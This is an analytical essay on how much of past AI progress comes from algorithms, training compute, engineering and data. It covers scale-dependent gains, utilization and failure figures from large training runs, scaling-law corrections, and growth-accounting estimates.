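Progress was far slower for small models. At about 1e15 FLOP, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, or about 76-fold after adding rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts, data and tokenizers. The gain from algorithms alone may have been only about 20-fold at 1e16 FLOP. Moore's law would have made hardware 32 times as efficient over ten years, so at that scale algorithms may have improved less than chips did.

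*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view of the years since the transformer, guessing that other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year.

### Progress relative to what?

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year, using 4.1 times as much compute each time and changing nothing else. If mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, the gain over a dense transformer stays at 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero. But by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

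Both rates are correct, but the first measures how much better methods are becoming than other current methods, while the second measures how far a frontier model has moved ahead of what an LSTM could do. A study that fits one efficiency trend to models from 2012 to 2023 mixes the two, because compute rose throughout the period.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay, estimates the size of this effect from an earlier version of the results. Along the actual path of training compute from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, without which the doubling time would be much longer.

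The extent to which algorithmic gains depend on scale affects how quickly a legal cap on the size of training runs would have to fall to keep limiting capabilities. Forethought argues that if most past gains required larger runs, a fixed cap would hold back capabilities for longer than the usual estimate of threefold yearly progress implies. The argument applies best to pre-training algorithms. Better data and distillation could still make small runs more capable.

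### How far the extrapolation reaches

The models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the total of 3,360 applies to a run about five orders of magnitude larger than the LSTM experiments. The gap is even larger for an equivalent LSTM. To match a well-allocated transformer trained with 1.3e22 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1.7e25 FLOP, roughly eight orders of magnitude more than Gundlach and colleagues used to train their LSTMs.

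Small errors in the scaling exponents have large effects on the estimated total gain. Making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP, gave totals from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the earlier estimate of 22,000, so the difference between the two totals is weak evidence that anything is missing. The main qualitative result is more reliable, since the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

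Tuning is another source of doubt. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but published little about scaling LSTMs. An influential LSTM recipe recommended dropout, which guards against overfitting, but in one small test, removing it cut an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untested settings might improve the slope as well as the starting point. Something similar happened with SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for transformers, until a recent study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

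The estimate may also be too low for mixture-of-experts models, for which Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain based on other papers. Forethought cites a sevenfold gain at 1e22 FLOP in one study and a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP in another, with the advantage growing with compute in both. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post introducing the paper, suggests that estimates differ because dense and mixture-of-experts models need very different numbers of tokens per active parameter at equal compute. A comparison that does not tune each model separately will therefore understate the gain.

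The gain from an algorithm can also shrink with scale. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, data filtering helped small models more than large ones. Forethought expects the gain from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured a function like f(C) for reinforcement learning.

### Can small experiments find large gains?

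A laboratory without much compute might never notice an improvement that helps only in large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Jack Sanderson and colleagues, divides algorithmic advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which give small models little benefit or even harm them.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes experiments in which the team added several advances to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no training gain. From published results, the team estimated that the transformer reduces the compute needed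 by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

The experiments provide little support for that conclusion. A commenter on a repost of the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that the only compute-dependent advance the team tested was multi-query attention, which is meant to make models cheaper to run, not to lower their loss. The commenter adds that the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention were all first demonstrated in runs of around 1e19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs. An improvement can have a much larger effect at scale and still be visible in a small experiment, especially if researchers compare how quickly performance improves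 with compute as well as the scores themselves.

Gundlach and colleagues' results support the commenter on the transformer, which was already several times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP. Chinchilla's allocation is a better example for Josephson, since its gain was close to 1x until runs became much larger. But more careful small runs might have revealed Kaplan's mistake sooner, because Porian and colleagues later traced it to details of the experiments.

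Small tests can also overstate the gain from an algorithm at larger scale. Epoch AI's essay on software progress quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Josephson argues that large laboratories can screen out such failures with experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. Those runs are small by frontier standards, but most independent researchers can't afford them. On this view, compute helps a laboratory choose between ideas even when the laboratory is no better at coming up with them.

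### Two ways to calculate a yearly gain

Scale dependence matters most for forecasts in which AI systems improve their own methods while training compute stays almost constant. If past gains depended on rising compute, extrapolating from them would overstate future gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small, because of how AI companies probably measure their progress.

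He gives an invented example. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 1e25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3e25 FLOP, using new algorithms. It could calculate the year's efficiency gain in two ways:

1. At the new scale, the company estimates how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 1e26 FLOP, the gain is 1e26/3e25, or about 3.3.
2. At the old scale, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 1e25 FLOP, then estimates how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If the answer is 2.5e25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5.

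A forecast that holds compute constant should use the second number. Davidson guesses that the rumored gains of tenfold a year were calculated with the first method. But he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, so training compute has little time to grow between when an algorithm is discovered and when its gain is measured.

The power-law formula illustrates why the interval between comparisons matters. Suppose training compute grows fourfold in a year and the year's new methods steepen the curve as much as the switch from LSTMs to transformers did, so that their gain grows as C^0.33. A single comparison at the end of the year would overstate the gain by a factor of 4^0.33, or about 1.6. If the improvement came evenly through the year and the company compared each quarter's methods with the previous quarter's, compute would grow only 1.4-fold between comparisons, and the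 total overstatement would be a factor of about 1.4^0.33, or 1.12.

Anson Ho is more pessimistic in Epoch AI's essay. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency, but the two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the measured progress came from better data and from using a few scale-dependent innovations in ever larger training runs. Forecasting models that attribute progress to researchers and their experiments, and leave out the growth of training compute, may therefore greatly overstate what research alone can achieve.

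He is cautious about the evidence for this, calling the jump from small experiments to frontier compute a heroic extrapolation. He also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. Researchers might also find improvements that work well without larger runs, though he suspects this is hard.

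Davidson and Anson Ho agree on the direction of the correction but not on its size. The LSTM comparison supports a large correction to rates measured against decade-old methods. The same correction would be too large for the figures of a company that compares its new transformer with last quarter's, because that comparison leaves out most of the effect. Forethought adds that larger runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, in which case past progress at fixed compute could be a poor guide in either direction. Davidson asks companies to publish the results of both calculations, which would measure the difference directly.

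## Where engineering quality enters

The gain from a new method depends partly on how well a team implements it. Engineering determines how much arithmetic a cluster of chips completes, how much a model learns from that arithmetic, and whether a very large training run is possible.

### From chips to useful computation

Four factors determine how much arithmetic goes into a model:

Useful FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × productive time

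Productive time is the time a cluster spends on training steps that end up in the final model. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second run for 100 days, and 90% of that time is productive. They complete 3.1e25 FLOP at 40% utilization and 2.3e25 at 30%. The lower utilization raises the final loss from 1.894 to 1.898, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. The developer would need a third more chips or a third more time to make up the difference.

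Engineers calculate utilization from the number of tokens a run processes per second, the operations per token and the chips' advertised peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%, but this target gets harder to reach as clusters grow, because chips spend more time exchanging results. One common way of spreading a model's parameters over 64 chips has a communication overhead of about 10% to 15%. Scattering a 512-chip job across a data center can make it two to three times slower.

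A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected the published utilization of five well-known systems. The table adds Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model or training system | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
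| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% |
| Beam (Reflection) | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |

Beam got more useful work from each chip than Llama 3.1 did, despite its low figure, because its chips are much faster. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and Reflection uses a peak of 2,250 trillion for Beam's chips. Beam got about 470 trillion useful operations per second from each chip, compared with 375 to 425 trillion for Llama 3.1. Chips may also be unable to reach their advertised peak. In *LLMQ* (2025), an Nvidia L40S reached only three quarters of its advertised speed on a large matrix multiplication, the operation such chips do best.

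Analysts use utilization to convert FLOP into chip time and cost, as *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) does with the Llama 3.1 range. At 40% utilization, 1e24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours.

Everyday jobs often run less efficiently than well-known ones. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) reviewed a group of Nvidia's internal clusters and found that training utilization averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their utilization, and some of the reports were wrong. One job reported 54% because the software's formula for counting operations did not fit the model's architecture, while counters on the chips showed 26%. An analyst who relied on the reported figure would have estimated about twice the true training compute.

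Utilization can also improve during a run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs that began with a simple version of the training code, which engineers kept improving while the models trained. Utilization rose by a factor of 1.25 for a dense model and 1.58 for a mixture-of-experts model. Reflection cut the time per training step by 10% by replacing one routine that had occupied so much of each chip that communication with other chips had to wait.

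### Failures and lost time

Wan and colleagues cite Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours while training large models on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 27 minutes. After a failure, the run usually goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and repeats the work done since then. The 16,000-GPU cluster loses 6% of its time if each failure sets the run back ten minutes, and 36% if each sets it back an hour.

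Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days and included 103 recoveries. The median wait before the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, and the chips then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal utilization. Productive time was 77% of the whole run, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. For the last fifth of the steps, engineers adjusted the alarms, the timing of checkpoints and the detection of faulty hardware, and productive time rose from 73% to 92%.

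Beam's figures also provide a check on the formula. Multiplying its number of chips, peak speed, productive time and average utilization of 18% (lower than 21% because of the slow restarts) gives 3.6e24 FLOP. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3e24 FLOP.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on a system that keeps going with fewer chips when some fail, so most interruptions delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats, so roughly 89% of the time went to new progress. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% productive time for a three-month ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance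 kept spare machines ready and could change the training code in about a minute, instead of the 8 to 13 minutes it took to rebuild the whole job.

Some hardware faults do not stop a run. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without any error message, and the next exchange of results can spread the mistake to every other chip. *Gemini* (2023) estimated that such events would affect training every week or two. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's system repeated about 0.25% of steps because of suspicious measurements, and 6% of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault. In one case at ByteDance, engineers tested for more than eight hours to find the faulty machines.

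### How settings changed a scaling law

Scaling laws describe runs with good settings. A run with a poor learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) uses the same compute but ends with a higher loss. At Chinchilla's compute budget, a run whose loss is only 0.02 too high does no better than a well-tuned run with half the compute.

Bad settings can also distort the scaling law if they harm small models more than large ones. This was a major reason Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about the exponent relating the best model size to compute, which Kaplan put at 0.73 and Hoffmann at about 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues had first found 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update.

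Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result on two collections of web text and then corrected one thing at a time. They analyzed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Match the warmup to model size | 0.60 | 0.60 |
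| Match learning rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The largest change came from how compute was counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers at the start of the network and those that turn the results back into token probabilities at the end. The final conversion takes up a larger share of the arithmetic in small networks than in large ones, so omitting it understated compute by about 90% for the smallest models and 10% for the largest.

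Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, identified the same cause mainly by calculation. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, they estimated that

N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the conversion parameters. When N is 1 million, the total is 5.7 million. When N is 1 billion, the total is 1.05 billion. Kaplan's way of counting therefore turns a 182-fold increase in size into a thousandfold one. Pearce and Song put this relationship into the Chinchilla loss formula and simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. The exponent came out at 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, although the formula's true exponents are 0.51 and 0.46. They also trained five tiny models with up to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the conversion parameters gave 0.74.

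The warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, caused a separate problem. Kaplan and colleagues made it about 1.57 billion tokens long for every model. At small budgets, that was about as much text as the best run would have used in total. Small models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, so the best models at low budgets were smaller than they should have been, and the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really does. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

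Kaplan's fixed batch size of about 520,000 tokens also left the small models with only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and another optimizer setting separately for each model size. For Chinchilla's training compute, the resulting scaling law predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that Kaplan's learning rate did not decline on a schedule suited to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this had little effect on the exponent, and they reproduced the Chinchilla exponent with a constant learning rate. A declining rate still gave a lower loss, especially at larger compute budgets.

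Both teams identify the same main cause but disagree about the warmup. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to counting alone. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.72 when they used tuned settings, Kaplan's counting and his long warmup together, so the warmup's contribution to the published figure of 0.73 is uncertain.

None of these corrections required a better algorithm. A shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets but hardly changed it at the largest ones tested. Errors like these change the slope of the fitted curve because they shrink with scale.

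### Carrying settings to larger models

Tuning a frontier run by trial and error would take too much compute, so engineers tune small models and extrapolate. Porian and colleagues fitted power laws to the best batch size and learning rate for models with 5 million to 108 million parameters. They then trained a model with 901 million parameters using the predicted settings, and its loss matched the expected curve. The search for settings took 2e20 FLOP, which is more compute than one of their simpler scaling experiments used. They concluded that a search with 1.4e19 FLOP would have given similar settings.

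Such rules are approximate. An earlier DeepSeek study fitted its own rules. Its recommended batch sizes differed from those of Porian and colleagues by less than 60%, but its learning rates differed by a factor of two to three.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the training settings for two models. DeepSeek trained the smaller one, with 284 billion parameters, using a peak learning rate of 0.00027 and batches of up to 75.5 million tokens. For the larger one, with 1.6 trillion parameters, it used a lower peak rate of 0.0002 and batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. It also switched most parameters from AdamW to Muon, a newer optimizer, and scaled Muon's updates so that it could reuse AdamW's learning rate.

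### Bugs and loss spikes

Moving to new chips or a larger cluster can expose errors in code that seemed to work. When Reflection moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it found that a widely used attention kernel, FlashAttention-4, gave incorrect results for the layer dimensions in its early models. Reflection halved the affected dimension and saw no loss of quality in its experiments.

Software and hardware faults can look alike. Wan and colleagues counted 62 crashes from illegal memory access in one month of large ByteDance jobs; 41 came from users' code and 21 from the hardware or its supporting software. ByteDance's engineers sometimes check a code change by going back a few steps, rerunning them and confirming that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit.

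A loss spike is a sudden rise in loss during training. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to chance. Ling's developers could not eliminate spikes. When their system detected one, it skipped the update and put the same text into a later batch.

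DeepSeek found that going back to an earlier checkpoint restored its V4 models only temporarily, because the spikes returned. They coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make those values worse. DeepSeek used two remedies:

- After a spike, the system went back a short way and temporarily chose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. This made training about 20% slower while it was active.
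- Throughout training, the code limited some of the values inside the network, for example to between −10 and 10.

Both worked without reducing the models' performance, but DeepSeek does not fully understand why.

### Making large runs possible

Some engineering matters only for large models, which could not be trained without it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up 1 terabyte. Wan and colleagues note that Adam, the standard optimizer, needs six times as much memory as the parameters, which brings the total to about 7 terabytes. No single chip holds that much, so engineers split the model across many chips.

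In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of each layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. A pipeline leaves chips idle while it fills and empties. If four groups process 12 pieces of text, the job takes 15 turns and each group works in 12 of them, so the chips are idle 20% of the time. With 48 pieces, the idle share falls to 6%, but all those pieces have to fit into one batch. Links between chips are much faster within a rack than between racks, so Reflection kept the heaviest data exchanges within racks of 72 chips. It used 64 chips in each rack for the main job and kept the other eight to replace any that failed.

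Instability can also appear only when a model has many layers. Hyper-connections, a recent change to the transformer, widen the path that carries information from one layer to the next. DeepSeek found that they often made training numerically unstable in models with many layers. If each layer amplified a signal by 10%, the signal would grow 1.8-fold over 6 layers but more than 300-fold over the 61 layers of the largest V4 model. DeepSeek solved the problem by restricting how the layers can mix signals, so that the mixing itself never amplifies them. Google attributes much of Gemini 2.5's improvement in pre-training to work on stability.

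Long texts create a different obstacle. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter leaves out attention, which adds roughly

12 × layers × width × text length

operations per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention adds 15% to the arithmetic at a length of 8,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it takes 19 times as much arithmetic as everything else. DeepSeek-V4 stores earlier text in compressed form and attends to only part of it. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory for earlier text that DeepSeek's previous model needed, although it has more active parameters.

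Beam's utilization fell from 21% in pre-training to 13.7% at a text length of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Part of this drop probably comes from how Reflection counts. Its figures exclude the core arithmetic of attention, which was about 2% of the total in pre-training but is a larger share in long texts. They also exclude recalculation, in which chips save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later.

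A small test on short texts would miss most of these benefits, as Josephson's test of multi-query attention did. The compute-equivalent gain from such a method may be close to 1 in the test but undefined in a large run, because the old method would not run at that scale.

### Counting the same gain twice

After Reflection cut the time per step by 10%, the same chips could do about 11% more training per hour. An analyst who measures the FLOP performed would count this gain as extra compute, while one who measures chip-hours or dollars would count it as better efficiency. Multiplying the growth in FLOP by the gain per dollar counts the 11% twice.

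Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Dario Amodei's estimate of progress probably includes a lot of double counting. Amodei guessed in 2025 that new methods and more efficient use of hardware were together producing about a fourfold gain each year. Over seven years, that rate would produce about a 16,000-fold gain, and Byrnes thinks Amodei's description implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have produced less than a tenfold gain, so most of the total would have to come from elsewhere.

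He doubts that engineering can fill the gap. With the hardware and model fixed, better code might run 20 times as fast as a careless first version, or 3 times as fast as one that engineers had already worked on for months. But utilization can't exceed 100%, and a number can't be stored in less than one bit, so these gains can't keep multiplying year after year. Engineers already have to work hard just to keep utilization steady as clusters grow.

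Byrnes gives an example of possible double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them lower its utilization from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. If the number of chips doubled, useful computation has also doubled. But if the company counts the repair as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and multiplies it by the growth in chips, it will report a threefold increase. The same can happen when staff adapt training to a new chip that supports lower precision, because the chip's higher speed per dollar already includes the gain from lower precision.

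To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that he chose to show that his account could fit the total.

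One reader pointed out that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not the average since 2018, so he did not claim the gain of 16,000. Byrnes changed his wording but would be surprised if progress had been much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find. Another reader assumed that Amodei's figure included better data, although the passage in question mentions only architecture and hardware.

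The commenter who collected the utilization figures argued that an earlier draft had overstated the gains from engineering, since utilization varied by less than a factor of two over six years. That narrow range supports Byrnes's claim that these gains have a ceiling. But the same commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated the gains from better algorithms, and listed many algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested.

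The evidence for a ceiling is stronger than the evidence that Amodei double-counted. Amodei gives his examples in dollars, says that new generations of hardware also shift the curve, and notes that his team's older estimate of 1.68 times a year left out efficiency and hardware. His figure of 4 may therefore be a gain per dollar, which can correctly include cheaper chips. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that computation per dollar grows by 30% a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain per dollar is about a threefold gain per FLOP. A forecaster who multiplied the full factor of 4 by the growth in training FLOP would then count cheaper hardware twice.

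## How much of past progress each input explains

Economists use growth accounting to divide an economy's past growth among machines, labor and productivity. Forecasters can do the same for AI with effective compute, the product of training compute and training efficiency. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold. Compute's share is then

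ln 4.5/(ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.50/2.60 = 58%

If efficiency grows tenfold, compute's share falls to 40%. Published estimates of the efficiency gain cover a wider range than that.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 79% |
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training | 58% |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess, all training | 40% |
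| 60 | Scher's high figure, catch-up progress | 27% |

Cunningham and colleagues list the first figure beside a second one from the same research, 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. The second figure would put compute's share at 62%. These shares don't show what would have happened with less compute, because laboratories also use compute to find better methods. With less of it, efficiency would probably have grown more slowly too.

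### When the order changes the answer

When the gain from a method depends on scale, even perfect measurements would not give a unique split of progress between algorithms and compute. For example, a developer might move from an LSTM trained with 1e19 FLOP to a transformer trained with 1e23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 133 at the lower budget and 2,740 at the higher one. An LSTM would need about 27 million times the starting compute to match the final model.

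If the developer scales up first and then switches to the transformer, extra compute contributes a factor of 10,000 and the transformer a factor of 2,740, so compute accounts for 54% of the total gain on a log scale. If the developer switches first, the transformer contributes a factor of only 133 and extra compute a factor of 206,000, which raises compute's share to 71%.

Both calculations are correct. The transformer and the extra compute together produce a factor of about 21 that neither would have produced alone, and arithmetic cannot determine which of them should get credit for it. Averaging over the two orders gives compute 63% of the credit, but using the average to get a single number is a convention. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among players.

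### A regression on 809 models

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson used Shapley values in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* to explain why some models score higher than others. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After correcting each score y for guessing, they fitted

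ln(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

C is training compute, δ is the effect of the release period (there are three), ν is the effect of the developer, and ε is whatever else makes a model better or worse than expected. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A model that scored 30% would then score 49%.

Dividing any of the other effects by β gives its compute-equivalent gain in powers of ten. For the last period, δ is 0.69, so the gain is 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a similar model from the last one. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this shared progress was roughly 3.5-fold a year.

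Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The developer explained 14% and the release period about 7%, which leaves 47% for differences between individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%.

The most efficient developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as the small developers that served as the baseline, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

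Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their data from the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, GPT-4.5. They also compared two small models that each scored just above 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. The table gives each factor's contribution to the change in log-odds, the left side of the regression.

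| Factor | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, the score rose from 30% to 85%, and compute alone accounts for more than all of that rise. GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. In the second comparison, better methods cut compute 50-fold with no loss of performance.

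### How far to trust the frontier result

Mertens and colleagues summarize their result for frontier models as compute explaining 80% to 90% of performance, based on figures of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Both figures are shares of a model's level of performance, so they depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce them with a starting point of 1e18 FLOP. A starting point of 1e21 FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

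The choice of models matters more. The starting point, Llama 2 70B, was not at the frontier of its time, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was far stronger. Compute rose 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and the end-point model, released 19 months later, whereas growth of 4.5-fold a year would have raised it only 11-fold. With shared progress of 7.5-fold, compute accounts for 81% of the growth in effective compute if it rose 5,000-fold, and 54% if it rose 11-fold.

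The compute figures are also weak. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They put GPT-4.5 at about 100 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. If GPT-4.5 actually used a tenth of the compute they assumed, compute would account for 84% of the rise in log-odds, with the coefficients unchanged.

They repeated the analysis without those estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the last period, and reported that compute still dominated, contributing 1.5 of the 1.8 rise between the two scores. But their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6e25 FLOP, matches a count of all 671 billion parameters, and this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3e24 FLOP and cuts compute's contribution to 0.5, roughly a quarter of the rise. This correction is rough, because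 a new fit with corrected figures would also change the coefficients, but it removes much of the support that the second analysis gave to the first.

The factor of 7.5 for shared progress varies with the sample. The same conversion gives 2.2 for the 122 models from major developers, where the period effect is not statistically significant, and 51 for the larger half of those models. The coefficient on compute is much lower in that half, so the same improvement in scores corresponds to far more compute.

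The developer and model effects combine several inputs that a forecaster would want to separate. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models largely on text written by stronger models, so a high developer effect may reflect data more than algorithms or engineering. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a model with 15 billion parameters and training the remainder on that model's outputs. The 50-fold cut in compute doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Most of the data came from a leaderboard on which many models were fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues gave each of these the token count of its base model, so the model effect includes most of the effect of fine-tuning.

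Some developers may also have prepared their models for the test. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of difficult math problems, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles within companies grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, which they suggest is because some developers targeted math.

The study left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because data on the compute they used at answer time wasn't available. Including them hardly changed the Shapley shares but made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on scale. The study therefore mostly describes the period before reasoning training and can't show how much that training contributed afterward.

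### GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the cost

Comparing just two models avoids the statistical problems, but it still doesn't show how much each input contributed. The small model nanochat matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost, which means the cost fell 2.5-fold a year over seven years. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, while nanochat took three hours on eight H100s.

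The table turns the factors that Byrnes guessed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* into shares of the saving.

| Source of the saving | Guessed factor | Share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimized code | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

His hardware factor is seven years of growth in computation per dollar at 30% a year. His data factor reflects the difference between the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2 and FineWeb-Edu, which is carefully selected educational text.

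The chips' peak speeds offer a check on Byrnes's guesses. A TPU v3 can perform about 123 trillion operations per second, and an H100 about 989 trillion. Multiplying chips, hours and peak speed shows that nanochat had about 28 times less arithmetic available than GPT-2 did. If the chip counts are right, algorithms, code and data together saved a factor of 28, compared with the 100 that Byrnes's guesses multiply to. Cheaper hardware would account for the remaining factor of 21 in cost, nearly half of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale.

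Cunningham and colleagues give a much larger number for a related target. They attribute to algorithmic progress a 700-fold fall, between 2019 and 2026, in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pre-training loss. Including cheaper hardware would put the fall in cost well beyond nanochat's 600-fold.

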